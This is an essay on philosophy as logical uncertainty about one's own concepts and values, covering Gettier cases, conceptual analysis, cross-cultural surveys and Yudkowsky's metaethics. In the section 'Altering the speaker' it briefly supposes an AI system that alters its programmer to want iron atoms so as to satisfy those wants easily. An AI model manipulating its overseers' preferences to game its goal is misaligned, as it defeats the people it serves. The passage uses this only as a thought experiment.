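# Philosophical Questions as Logical Uncertainty about One's Own Concepts and Values

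## What it means to be uncertain about what one's own beliefs imply

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty that a person could reduce by thinking for longer, without observing anything new. Someone who knows how to calculate pi but has never calculated its millionth digit is logically uncertain about that digit. On one view of philosophy, a person who wonders what knowledge is, or whether a lie can be kind, is in much the same position, because the answer already follows from her concepts and values but she has not yet worked it out. This can be called "the computation view", though the name is not established. Its parts come from the analysis of concepts, theories of what people would value after reflection, and mathematical work on reasoners with limited computing power. The people who contributed one part did not necessarily accept the others.

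*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper on how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, describes a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An onlooker may know which program it runs and still be unable to predict the output. She may not know the input because it depended on a coin toss she did not see. This is *empirical* uncertainty, which she can resolve only by looking. Or the program may calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, and she has never worked that digit out. This is *logical* uncertainty, which thinking would help her reduce.

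People cope with logical uncertainty fairly well in practice. The mathematician Qiaochu Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, observes that most people asked for the 10^100th digit of pi would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about one tenth. They would do so even though the digit is not random and mathematicians have never proved that the ten digits occur equally often in pi. He also mentions prime numbers. Before anyone checks a large number N for divisors, a reasonable probability that it is prime is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. If 2 turns out not to divide it, the probability doubles to about 1 in 115, and if 3 does not either, it rises to about 1 in 77. The probability changes only because more arithmetic has been done, since N was either prime or not from the start.

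### Why ordinary probability theory has no room for it

The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, because B holds in every situation in which A does. Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If B is true, it is a truth of arithmetic, so it holds in every situation in which A does, and A implies B. Since A has probability 1, Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner who obeys the laws must be as sure of B as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If B is false, the same argument gives its negation probability 1, so B has probability 0. Every other statement that the axioms prove or refute must likewise have probability 1 or 0. This result assumes that the reasoner already knows every consequence of what she believes, which philosophers call *logical omniscience*.

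Yuan takes a second way of seeing the problem from a theorem he credits to the logician Haim Gaifman. Many different mathematical structures can satisfy the same set of axioms, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians call these structures the models of the theory. Probabilities for the theory's sentences obey the usual laws exactly when they match a random draw from its models, so that a sentence's probability is the chance that it is true in the model drawn. A theorem is true in every model, so it gets probability 1. If the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which is true in some models and false in others, so it can have a probability of 0.6 or any other value.

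Ordinary probability theory can handle uncertainty about questions that a person's axioms leave open, but not about questions that her axioms already answer. It therefore fails on philosophical questions if people's concepts and values already imply the answers.

In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), the statistician I. J. Good observed that one tenth is the natural probability that the millionth figure of pi is a 7, at least for betting purposes, but that his own axioms ruled this judgement out. One axiom required equivalent propositions to have equal probabilities. He proposed requiring this only if "you" have *seen* that the propositions are equivalent. A theorem then gets probability 1 only once somebody has proved it. A set of judgements that leads to a contradiction becomes unreasonable only when the contradiction is found, whereas under the old axiom it was unreasonable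 from the start. Good thought the rest of his theory would go through in much the same way, but he did not carry this out. He also noted that chess players and applied mathematicians constantly assume a result because it is very likely and a proof would take too long.

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking reached a similar position through an argument about betting. A standard defence of the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets on which she is bound to lose, called a Dutch book. But a person who bets on the wrong digit of pi is also bound to lose, and she cannot tell. Hacking concluded that the betting argument supports only a weaker rule, under which a person must be fully confident in a logical truth once she knows it is one.

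Both repairs allow for logical uncertainty but give very little guidance about it. Someone who has never calculated the millionth digit can, for no reason, give "it is a 7" a probability of nine tenths without breaking either rule. Garrabrant and colleagues object that the whole family of proposals does not settle what the probabilities should be before the reasoner finds a proof. They suggest, roughly, that no efficiently computable betting strategy should be able to win unlimited sums from the reasoner at limited risk.

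### The computation view as three claims

The step from digits to philosophy involves more than one assumption, and it helps to pull them apart:

1. There is a *specification*, a body of concepts, dispositions and values that a person already has and from which philosophical answers are supposed to follow.
2. The specification fixes those answers.
3. Philosophical progress is a bounded reasoner's approach to them. (A bounded reasoner has limited time and memory, and so does not know all the consequences of her beliefs.)

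Many philosophers once accepted that knowledge is justified true belief, meaning that to know something is to believe it with good reason and be right. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in a three-page paper. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. The question is whether he knew that his conclusion was true, since he had good reason to believe it but was right by luck.

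Saying that there is a specification means that a speaker already has certain dispositions before she hears this story. She is disposed to withhold the word "knows" from a lucky guesser, to withdraw it when she learns that the evidence was fake, and to treat one case as relevantly like another. She need not have a definition of knowledge in mind, and few people could produce one. Hardly anyone would deny that speakers have such dispositions.

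The claim that the specification *fixes* the answer is much stronger. It means that these dispositions together determine whether Smith knows, even for a speaker who has never heard of him. But they might conflict or fail to cover the case, just as nobody's grasp of the word "heap" determines how many grains of sand it takes to make one. The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended a claim of this strength for ethics, treating morality as the output of a fixed computation that nobody has finished running.

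On the computation view, a philosopher in 1962 who was confident that knowledge is justified true belief resembled someone who had guessed a digit of pi incorrectly. Gettier's counterexamples supplied a few steps of the calculation, and reading them should have lowered her confidence, although nothing in the world had changed. One can accept that people's dispositions settle whether Smith, the man in Gettier's examples, has knowledge, and still reject this as a general account of how philosophy advances. Perhaps most of its advances come from the sciences, or from people changing what they mean. But one cannot accept the account of progress while denying that philosophical questions have answers, since a reasoner cannot approach answers that do not exist.

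Philosophers usually describe such a reasoner as seeking *reflective equilibrium*, the state a person reaches by adjusting her judgements about cases and her general principles until they fit each other. Nelson Goodman described the procedure in the 1950s for rules of inference, and John Rawls later named it in his work on justice. Suppose someone accepts that knowledge is justified true belief and also judges that Smith does not know. To resolve the conflict, she might decide that Smith knows after all, or she might amend the principle, for instance by adding that the believer must not have reasoned through a falsehood. The amended principle fits the case, because Smith reasoned through the false belief that Jones would get the job. Then she hears about a driver in a district where, unknown to him, nearly all the barns are painted fronts. He happens to look at the one real barn and thinks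 "that is a barn". He has reasoned through no falsehood, yet many philosophers hesitate to say that he knows. If she shares their hesitation, she must adjust her principle or her judgement again.

The search for reflective equilibrium looks like calculation, except that its starting points are open to revision, whereas the axioms of arithmetic stay fixed. A judgement about the barn that counts as evidence against a principle today may be one she discards tomorrow. A defender of the computation view therefore cannot identify the specification with the judgements a person happens to make now. The specification has to be whatever determines which judgements the person would give up, and in exchange for what. One can reasonably doubt whether anything of that kind is definite enough to have a single output.

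### Why people find the view attractive

Much of the computation view's appeal is that it explains how philosophers can make surprising discoveries just by thinking. Gettier ran no experiment and reported no new fact, yet he persuaded most of his field. On this view, he drew out something his readers were already committed to, and it surprised them for the same reason that the result of a long division can surprise people. It would be hard to see how philosophers could make such discoveries by thinking alone if they were investigating something wholly outside themselves, or why the results should surprise them if they were only reporting how they use words.

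Gettier's case is a favourable example because agreement came quickly, which has not happened in debates about free will. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai suggests that philosophy is a general-purpose method of solving problems and has high computational complexity, so we should expect endless rounds of argument and counterargument. He may be right, but the endless argument is weak evidence for his view, because we would also expect it if there were no answers to reach.

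The other attraction is that philosophical reasoning might be modelled formally. Mathematicians have an exact account of what a proof is. Scientists have part of an account of how evidence supports a theory, in Bayesian probability. Daniel Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, describes it as partly a formalisation of reasoning that everyone already does by intuition. Philosophers have nothing comparable for their own work. Wei Dai (2023), in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, recounts how he moved from science to the philosophy of science, then to probability theory, which seemed to him an elegant solution to the philosophy of science, then to decision theory, and finally to asking what philosophers are doing when they come up with such theories. He wants a theory of how philosophical reasoning should ideally work, partly out of curiosity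 and partly so that people can build AI systems that do philosophy better than humans and have grounds to trust the results.

A calculation by the philosopher of mathematics David Corfield, in a comment under Yuan's post, suggests what such a model might contain. Someone has derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% sure that it is right. A friend tells her that if she sets the height to zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. She already knew the ring's area, so she learns only the logical fact that her formula yields it. A correct formula is certain to pass this test, and Corfield supposes a probability of 0.1 that hers is wrong and passes anyway. The probability of a pass is then 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and her confidence in the formula should rise to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. A logically omniscient reasoner could not make this update,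 because she would have known from the beginning whether the formula passed. Garber relaxed logical omniscience to allow for cases like this one, in which a scientist gains confidence in a theory on finding that it implies something long known.

The same reasoning can be applied to a definition of knowledge instead of the formula, and to Smith instead of the ring. If a philosopher has always judged that Smith does not know, and now finds that her definition implies this, she has reason to trust the definition more. The arithmetic is the same, but the initial 50% may not carry over, because it was the probability that the formula was *correct*. Cones have a surface area whatever anyone thinks about them, and the definition also needs something to be correct about.

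One commenter under Wei Dai's 2023 post suggests that there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences, and that people improvise from their priors and their surroundings. Wei Dai replies that this is definitely possible and that he wishes more people would study it. Not having found an answer can feel the same as there being no answer to find. If the verdict on Smith follows from a person's concepts, a probability of one half is a sensible response to an unfinished calculation. If it does not follow, further thought cannot legitimately move that probability to 0 or 1, and it is unclear what it was ever the probability of. Whether the comparison with pi is worth making depends on how many of the answers the specification fixes.

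New concepts raise a separate question, because nobody can assign a probability to a sentence containing a concept she lacks. The reasoner that Garrabrant and colleagues describe assigns probabilities to the sentences of a given formal language, so its vocabulary is complete before it starts. *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, from AI Impacts, instead describes philosophical reasoning as finding new ways to divide a domain into higher-level concepts, which physicists or economists can then use in their work. For example, some philosophers have tried to deal with the driver and the barn through the idea of a belief that could not easily have been false. That idea may have been implicit in the concept of knowledge that Gettier's readers already had, in which case naming it only helped them reach a verdict sooner. Or it may have settled a question that their old concept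 left open, in which case at least some philosophical progress is something other than working out what one is already committed to.

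## Philosophical answers as consequences of shared concepts

The most obvious source of the specification is the concepts that speakers of a language share. If the answer to "What is knowledge?" follows from the concept of knowledge, everyone who has the concept already has the means of answering. But then it is hard to see how anyone could learn anything from the answer. Philosophers worried about this problem long before there was a mathematical theory of bounded reasoners.

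### The paradox of analysis

The philosopher G. E. Moore thought much of philosophy consists of analyzing concepts. His standard example was that to be a brother is to be a male sibling. In a 1942 volume of essays on Moore's work, C. H. Langford raised a dilemma about such analyses. An analysis equates one expression with another. If the two expressions have the same meaning, the analysis amounts to "a brother is a brother", which everybody already knew. If they differ in meaning, the analysis is wrong. So an analysis cannot be both correct and informative. Moore admitted in the same volume that he had no clear solution.

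The dilemma assumes that someone who understands two expressions can tell at once whether they are equivalent. A logically omniscient reasoner could, but people often cannot. In *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice*, Timothy Williamson (2025) imagines a person who has counted the tiles along the sides of a square floor and is bad at multiplication. She may believe that there are 17² tiles without believing that there are 289. She understands both descriptions, and any floor that fits one must fit the other, but she hasn't done the multiplication. A correct analysis can likewise teach a bounded reasoner something, because she may understand both expressions without having worked out that they are equivalent.

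To escape the dilemma this way, a defender of analysis has to stop requiring sameness of meaning in the strictest sense, because few people would call "17²" and "289" synonyms even though they are equivalent. She can instead require that the equivalence follow from what a speaker already grasps, but many informative equivalences do not. Williamson's other example is a ring made of gold, which is a ring made of the element with atomic number 79. On a widely held view, these descriptions are also equivalent in every possible situation, but chemists had to discover this, and nobody could have worked it out just by thinking harder. A bounded reasoner can be ignorant of either equivalence, and the paradox doesn't help us decide whether a philosophical analysis is more like the arithmetical equivalence or the chemical one.

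Even if a philosophical question is like the one about the tiles, answering it may be much harder than doing a multiplication. "Knowledge is justified true belief" is a claim about every possible case, so it is more like Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, than like a claim about one digit of pi. One counterexample is enough to refute such a claim, which can't be proved by piling up favourable cases. Gettier found counterexamples to the claim about knowledge, and nobody since has found an analysis of knowledge that most philosophers accept.

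### Defining moral words by their role

Frank Jackson's *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998) contains the best-known modern defence of conceptual analysis. Jackson holds that the way people sort cases reveals a theory they have not put into words, and he calls the shared part of it folk theory. For moral words, he proposes turning this theory into definitions with a technique that Frank Ramsey invented and David Lewis developed.

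The analyst first writes down sentences that people who use moral words generally accept. Some lead from ordinary descriptions to moral ones, for example that killing somebody intentionally is usually wrong. Others connect moral words to each other, such as the claim that one person's right gives other people a duty. Others lead from moral judgements to motives, such as the claim that someone who judges an act to be right usually has some desire to do it. The analyst joins these sentences into one long sentence and replaces each moral word with a variable, say *x* for "right", *y* for "kind" and *z* for "fair". Rightness is then whichever property takes the place of *x* in the set of properties that makes the long sentence true, or nearly true.

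Lewis compared the technique to a detective who reconstructs a crime by three people he calls X, Y and Z, describing how each of them dealt with the victim and with the other two. If only one trio fits the story, it determines who X, Y and Z are, even before anyone knows their names. Each is identified partly through the others, but this isn't circular because the detective identifies all three together. "Right", "kind" and "fair" can be defined together in the same way. Whether a lie can be kind then depends on which property takes the place of *y* and whether some lies have it.

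But the sentences that people accept today conflict with each other, so Jackson defines moral words by *mature* folk morality, the theory that people would reach if they subjected their present one to enough debate and critical reflection. This is very close to the computation view, because the process starts from what people already accept and its result determines what "right" means. Jackson does not, though, describe the process as a calculation by reasoners with limited resources.

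Jackson also concedes that reflection might not lead everyone to the same place. There would then be several mature moralities, and people who belonged to different ones would mean different things by "right". If two communities had both finished reflecting, one might call it right to break a promise to save a stranger's life while the other called it wrong. On Jackson's account they would not be contradicting each other, any more than two people who use "bank" for different things. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment of this kind to argue against an earlier theory, and later used it against Jackson's. Most readers feel that the two communities disagree. If they do, then the speaker's own folk theory doesn't alone determine what makes an act right.

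### Judging cases without a definition

In *Constructing the World* (2012), David Chalmers holds that grasping a concept gives a person the ability to judge a case like Smith's, without needing a definition. Given enough information about how the world might be, she can judge whether the word would apply, so she has many conditional judgements of the form "if the world is like this, the term applies to that".

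Chalmers's main thesis is much bolder. He argues that an ideal reasoner could work out every other truth, by reasoning alone, from a description of the world that covers all of physics and everyone's conscious experiences, specifies who "I" am and when "now" is, and states that this is everything.

One conditional for "water" is that if the clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain and fills the lakes around here is H2O, then water is H2O. A person in 1700 could not have known that water is H2O, but if someone had explained the "if" part to her, she could have accepted the whole conditional without examining any water. She could also have accepted that if the same liquid turns out to have a different composition, XYZ, then water is XYZ. She would need chemistry only to find out which "if" part is true.

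Williamson adapts an example about knowledge from Bertrand Russell. A woman reads the time from a clock that, unknown to her, stopped exactly 48 hours earlier. She correctly believes that it is three o'clock and has no reason to distrust the clock, but she does not know that it is three o'clock. Readers can reach this verdict without further empirical research because the story already contains everything relevant. In terms of the computer with one input wire, a speaker who asks what water is has the program but is waiting for the input, while a speaker who asks whether the woman knows the time has both and only needs to run the program.

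Chalmers's ideal reasoner has no limits on time or memory. If his thesis is true, such a reasoner could work out the answers, but that leaves open how far a human could get and what she should believe in the meantime.

### Meanings that depend on the environment

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam persuaded most philosophers that what a word applies to can depend on things outside the speaker's head. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes is XYZ instead of H2O. In 1750, before modern chemistry, a speaker on Earth and her double on the other planet would have had the same dispositions to use the word "water". Yet she was talking about H2O and her double about XYZ. Kripke also argued that since water is in fact H2O, it could not have been anything else, even though people could learn this only by observation. If both are right, a speaker's dispositions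 do not determine what her word applies to, and the specification seems incomplete.

Jackson and Chalmers reply that there are two ways to think about a possible world. A person can suppose that the world really is that way, or take the actual world as given and describe the other as a way things might have been. This reply is called *two-dimensional* because the two ways of thinking correspond to the two dimensions of a table.

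| What the lakes around the speaker actually contain | Does "water" apply to the lake liquid in a world with H2O lakes? | Does "water" apply to the lake liquid in a world with XYZ lakes? |
|---|---|---|
| H2O | Yes | No |
| XYZ | No | Yes |

Kripke's point holds within each row. If the local liquid is H2O, "water" means H2O even in descriptions of worlds whose lakes contain something else. But a speaker who knows no chemistry can fill in the whole table. She needs chemists only to tell her which row describes her own environment. On this reply, the specification survives as a set of conditionals, and the environment determines which one applies. Putnam's own method gives the reply some support, since he described a planet and his readers worked out what they would say about it without any experiment.

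Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker objected in 1999 that speakers may be relying on empirical beliefs when they fill in such a table. If half the lakes turned out to contain H2O and half XYZ, a speaker might decide that there are two kinds of water, or that only one of the two liquids is water, and her concept may not have determined which answer is correct. Defenders can reply that the "if" part of each conditional should include every fact that could matter. The conditionals then become far too long for any actual speaker to consider, so it is difficult to test whether her concept determines the answers.

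The objection may apply to "knowledge" as well as "water". Hilary Kornblith has argued that knowledge is a natural phenomenon that biologists find in animals and can study there. If he is right, "knowledge" works more like "water" than Gettier's readers assumed, and they lacked some of the input after all.

### Williamson's objections

Williamson rejects the idea that understanding a word commits a speaker to particular truths. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), he describes two people who reject "Every vixen is a vixen", which seems as safe as any sentence. Peter thinks that a sentence beginning with "every" is true only if there are things of the kind it mentions, and a conspiracy theory has convinced him that foxes do not exist. Stephen thinks that "vixen" is vague, and that the sentence fails to be true because of borderline cases. Williamson thinks that both are mistaken but are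 competent speakers of English. Their neighbours would say that they have strange theories, not that they have failed to learn the word "every" or "vixen". If competent speakers can reject this sentence, they can reject any supposed conceptual truth.

A defender of the computation view can reply that people sometimes reject what follows from their concepts, just as a child who gets 17 × 17 wrong still understands the numerals. With enough good reasoning, Peter and Stephen would change their minds. This seems fair up to a point, but it depends heavily on what counts as "enough good reasoning". Peter would need better logic and better evidence about foxes, and neither is part of the concept of a vixen. If the reasoning that leads to philosophical answers can draw on everything a person knows, it is unclear in what sense the answers follow from her *concepts*. A defender could enlarge the specification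 to include the person's general standards of reasoning and evidence. That is probably the best move, but the computation view would then no longer be a theory about the meanings of words.

On Williamson's account, the Gettier verdict needs no special insight into concepts. When readers judge that the woman with the stopped clock does not know the time, he thinks they are assessing an ordinary "what if" statement, like "If I'd dropped the soup bowl, there would've been a mess". They imagine the situation and use their experience of the world to work out what would follow. He used to demonstrate how little the imagining matters by putting his lecture audiences in a real Gettier case. He would begin by explaining that he was not using PowerPoint because his only PowerPoint presentation had been a disaster, and later confess that he had never given one. Until the confession, his listeners had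 believed, truly and with good reason, that he had never given a *successful* PowerPoint presentation, but they had not known it, because they believed it on the basis of a lie. This real case refuted the old definition of knowledge as well as any imagined case could, and recognising that a real person does not know something does not look much like analysing a concept.

If so, epistemologists study knowledge itself, and the judgements people make before they have any theory are evidence about it, though they can mislead. Interviewed by Liu, Wen and Ren (2026) in *Foundations and Extensions of Logic*, Williamson refuses to call these judgements "intuitions" because the word makes them seem more mysterious than they are. He compares them to people's untutored beliefs about physics. Most people wrongly expect an object that is whirled around and released to keep moving in a curve, but nobody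 concludes that the ordinary concept of motion determines the object's path. If the verdict on Smith is like these beliefs about physics, speakers do have the dispositions that the computation view requires, but those dispositions do not determine the answer.

He takes this separation between dispositions and facts far in his theory of vagueness, which holds that words like "bald" and "tall" have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. If so, there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, and no amount of reflection on the concept would reveal it.

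### If philosophy is a science like the others

Williamson calls his position *anti-exceptionalism*. He holds that philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, and that it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. In the interview he says he counts any systematic and critical enquiry based on evidence as a science, including mathematics and history.

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post of April 2026, argues that if the methods of philosophy overlap heavily with those of the sciences, AI systems that can do science should also be able to do philosophy. And if philosophy advances through small contributions by thousands of people rather than rare leaps by visionaries, many copies of an AI system could work on its subproblems at the same time. The post's author nevertheless thinks, without much confidence, that Wei Dai is more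 likely to be right than Williamson. Dai finds it suspicious that the same AI methods should happen to work equally well for science and philosophy.

Wei Dai replied under the post that philosophy still lacks the kind of formal model that other fields have. His example for science is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that covers every hypothesis a computer program could express and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. He thinks philosophy has no counterpart because people understand the nature of mathematics and science much better. In his view, this understanding also lets people make faster progress in those fields and build AI systems that are good at them. He asks why our understanding of philosophy lags so far behind if philosophy is just one more science.

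Wei Dai's point is that there is no general formal account of what someone does when she asks whether a lie can be kind. Historians have no formal model of history either, and nobody thinks that this makes history exceptional. But a historian who weighs documents is weighing evidence about past events, which Solomonoff induction is supposed to cover, at least in principle. Williamson would not dismiss the request for a formal account of philosophy either. The abstract of *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better* (2025), a talk critical of him, lists formal modelling wherever possible among his recommendations to philosophers.

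A formal model of philosophy might settle less than Wei Dai hopes. In *Progress in Philosophy*, a thesis sceptical of philosophical progress, Geerdink (2019) points out that even successful formal frameworks rest on philosophical assumptions that remain disputed. Bayesian epistemology, for instance, assumes a good deal about what an ideally rational agent is like. A formal model of philosophy would presumably rest on some of the same disputed assumptions.

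Another commenter under the post doubts a comparison that anti-exceptionalism relies on. The post illustrates Williamson's view by saying that students of parthood study parthood and not the concept of it, just as ornithologists study birds and not the concept of a bird. The commenter does not find parthood nearly as distinct from our concept of it as birds are from ours. This seems to be the main disagreement between the two sides. Birds existed before anyone had a concept of them, and an ornithologist can correct her ideas by examining one. Animals presumably also knew where their food was before anyone had a concept of knowledge, so Williamson's view is fairly natural for knowledge. It is less natural for fairness, because it is hard to say what an investigator would examine apart from people's considered judgements about what is fair.

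### Whether people share the relevant dispositions

Jackson supported polling people about how they classify things when necessary, and said that everyone who presents Gettier's examples to a class is already conducting such a poll. In a poll that Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich published in 2001, most students from Western backgrounds judged that the person in a Gettier case did not know, but only 43% of those from East Asian backgrounds and 39% of those from South Asian backgrounds agreed. If speakers disagree about the verdict, it cannot follow from a concept they all share. But each of the Asian groups had only 23 people, all of them read the story in English, and several later attempts to find the same differences failed.

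Stich also worked on a survey that suggested the opposite. In *Gettier Across Cultures*, Machery, Stich and colleagues (2015) questioned 521 people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in their own languages. They analysed only 245 people's answers, mainly because they excluded anyone who thought the beliefs in the stories were unjustified and so was not considering a justified true belief. In one story, Paul's wife, Mary Jones, is late home. He rings a hospital and learns that a Mary Jones has been admitted. This is a different woman, but his wife happens to be in another hospital after a heart attack. The researchers asked whether Paul knows that his wife is in hospital.

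The researchers asked this both as a plain question, with the answers "knows" and "doesn't know", and as a contrastive question, with the answers "knows" and "feels like he knows but doesn't actually know". On the contrastive question, 65% to 95% of participants denied that he knew, depending on the country and the story, and the countries did not differ significantly. On the plain question, only about a third of the Bengali speakers in India denied it. Machery and colleagues suspect that the usual Bengali word for knowing, *jáná*, also covers something closer to believing.

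When participants answered the same question about a man looking at a red table in good light, far fewer of them denied that he knew its colour, which suggests that the contrastive wording alone does not lead people to deny knowledge. The researchers still did not conclude that everyone has the same concept. The concept of knowledge in each language might require something more than justified true belief, but the extra requirement could differ between languages.

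*The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, by Machery, Stich and colleagues, reports a larger survey, which used the story about Paul with 2,230 people (after exclusions) at 24 sites and in 17 languages. On the contrastive question, every site except one had a majority, usually between 70% and 90%, who denied that Paul knew. The exception was a sample of about 20 Bedouins in Israel. Answers to the plain question varied much more. In France, Italy, Lebanon and Iran, and among the Bedouins, significantly fewer than half said that Paul did not know, and at about half of all the sites the answers were too close to an even split to show a majority either way. This survey had no equivalent of the red table, so it is harder to rule out that the contrastive wording produced some of the agreement.

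Its findings about individuals matter at least as much for the computation view. Participants took a short test that psychologists use to measure how much people stop to reflect, with questions whose obvious answers are wrong. People with perfect scores had between two and three times the odds of denying that Paul knew, compared with people who got every question wrong. That is roughly what one would expect if the verdict followed from a shared concept and some people had carried the reasoning further. But more conscientious people were *less* likely to deny it. In the paper's illustration, if 80% of the least conscientious people denied knowledge, about 60% of the most conscientious would. This is not what one would expect if everyone were working out the same answer, and nobody has a good explanation for it.

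The type of story also matters. Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, collected usable answers from more than 4,700 people in 19 countries and regions. Each participant read three stories, one in which the main character knew something in the ordinary way, one in which the character was right by luck, and one in which the character was wrong. Participants were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in the ordinary cases than in the lucky ones. The stories all involved lookalikes, such as the one about a driver who sees the only real barn among painted fronts. The size of the effect varied between stories and was smallest in the story of a man who correctly identifies a rare squirrel in a place full of near-identical squirrels of another species. Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey, in *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian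 Nationalities*, compared cases in which a person's evidence is genuine with cases in which it only appears to be evidence, and some results differed between the United States and India.

If a concept is a set of dispositions that each person has separately, the 10% to 30% of respondents at most sites who attributed knowledge to Paul may have been reporting their own concept accurately. Jackson could say that they have a slightly different concept or that they made a mistake they would correct on reflection, but a survey of first reactions can't be used to determine which is true. On Williamson's view, the majority verdict doesn't settle whether Paul has knowledge, because even a universal verdict could result from a fault in the way human minds work.

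The experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe argued in 2019 that philosophers had drawn the wrong lesson from two decades of such research. He said most studies find that people's reactions to philosophical cases are surprisingly stable across demographic groups, and he later extended the claim to changes of situation, such as the order of the cases. Stich and Machery replied that his picture of the research was misleading and passed over many studies that did find differences. The dispute is partly about what counts as stable. In Stich and Machery's own 24-site survey, the majority gave the same answer to one question about Paul at nearly every site, but on the other question majorities in France and Italy gave the opposite answer to majorities in Britain and Brazil.

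## Values as the output of a computation not yet run

The specification could also be a person's own values, instead of the concepts she shares with other speakers. This version of the computation view allows for more disagreement, because two people with different values can each have something definite to work out. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in a series of blog posts between 2008 and 2012, partly because he wanted to build AI systems that do what is right and needed to know what that meant.

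### Dividing a pie

In *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), Yudkowsky imagines three people who come across a pie in unclaimed territory at the same moment. Yancy thinks each of them should get a third. Zaire wants the whole pie. Xannon thinks a fair division would give equal weight to everyone's ideas about what is fair. Yudkowsky sides with Yancy because none of the three has a special claim to the pie. He thinks fairness here amounts to a mathematical procedure that takes the situation as input and gives each person a third.

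Yudkowsky rejects Xannon's proposal as circular. If "fair" meant "whatever everyone thinks is fair", people's thoughts about fairness would not be about anything, just as nobody could have learned to count if "number" meant "whatever anyone thinks is a number". Zaire might complain that Yudkowsky has simply chosen the definition he likes. Yudkowsky replies that mathematicians who write down axioms for the counting numbers are making clear what they are talking about, not ordering anyone to believe something without proof. He thinks the idea of equal division does the same for fairness. If Zaire uses the word for something else, he is talking about a different subject rather than making a mistake about fairness.

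Yudkowsky thinks that in more complicated cases, people can disagree about fairness for several reasons. One person may have reasoned badly from her own principles. For example, if there is only enough pie to keep one of the three alive, she may conclude that they must divide it equally and all starve, when her principles imply that they should draw lots. Or she may have her facts wrong, for instance by thinking there are two pies. Or the people may mean different things by "fair", in which case they just want different things. Only bad reasoning resembles getting a digit of pi wrong, and it can be very hard to tell whether someone has reasoned badly or means something else by "fair".

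### Altering the speaker

Suppose someone slips a man a pill that makes him want to kill people. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that it would still be wrong for him to kill anyone. He compares "right" with "sexy", which people can treat as a function of two inputs, an admirer and the person admired. They can also use "sexy" to mean one particular admirer's taste, which leaves the person admired as the only input. Yudkowsky thinks "right" has only one input, the situation. He uses the word to refer to a fixed computation whose result depends on whether anyone was killed, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and many other things. The pill changes which computation guides the man's behaviour, but it doesn't change the result of the original one.

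The man might now sincerely say that killing is right. On Yudkowsky's account, he would be using "right" for a different computation, so he would not be contradicting what he said the day before. Most people would say that he is contradicting it, and that he is now wrong. Horgan and Timmons raised the same difficulty for Jackson, but with two communities instead of one man at two different times.

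In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky contrasts an ordinary calculator with an odd one. When someone presses the keys for 2 + 3, the ordinary calculator computes 2 + 3. The odd one computes what it will display in response, so any number it displays is correct. He thinks a person deciding what she should do is like the ordinary calculator, because if she were only asking "What will I decide?", she could not get the answer wrong.

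He came to this view by imagining an AI system whose goal is to do whatever its programmer wants. The system could alter the programmer to strongly want something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then supply huge quantities of it. Hardly anyone would welcome this beforehand, so people evidently care about more than having their wants satisfied. A commenter objected that people who take up ascetic philosophies do try to make their desires easier to satisfy. That seems true, but they usually do so for a reason they already accept, such as peace of mind.

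Yudkowsky's fixed computation includes both a person's present values and the arguments that would change her mind if she heard them. He regards her present values as an approximation to those she would have after hearing all these arguments, but only "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". He doesn't claim that the computation settles every question.

### Finding out without looking

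People sometimes reach a moral conclusion without learning any new facts. In *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* (2008), Yudkowsky describes someone who sees a slave being whipped and does not at first think slavery is wrong. He goes home, imagines himself in the slave's place, and decides that it is. Yudkowsky compares him to someone who counts 19 pebbles along one side of a rectangle and 103 along the other, and later works out that there are 1,957 without looking at the pebbles again. He also points out that people who think separately about a moral question reach the same conclusion more often than chance would explain, as expected if they were doing the same calculation.

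One commenter found a weak point in this comparison. If nine out of ten calculators showed 19 × 103 as 1,967, she could count out pebbles to check, but she can check a moral conclusion only against other people's conclusions. Yudkowsky had mentioned Goodstein sequences, number sequences that can run too long to act out with all the pebbles in the universe. Mathematicians don't need pebbles for these because they have proved that every such sequence eventually ends, but someone who wonders whether slavery is wrong has no count or proof to rely on.

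In a later online discussion, one participant compared uncertainty about morality with uncertainty about the rules of chess. Two people can be talking about the same game while holding different beliefs about its rules. Another replied that he could settle any doubt about chess by reading a book or checking the international federation's website, but learning everything about fish would not settle whether he cared about their suffering. He said there are several ways to get from the facts about his brain to a description of his values, and he did not think that one of them had to be correct.

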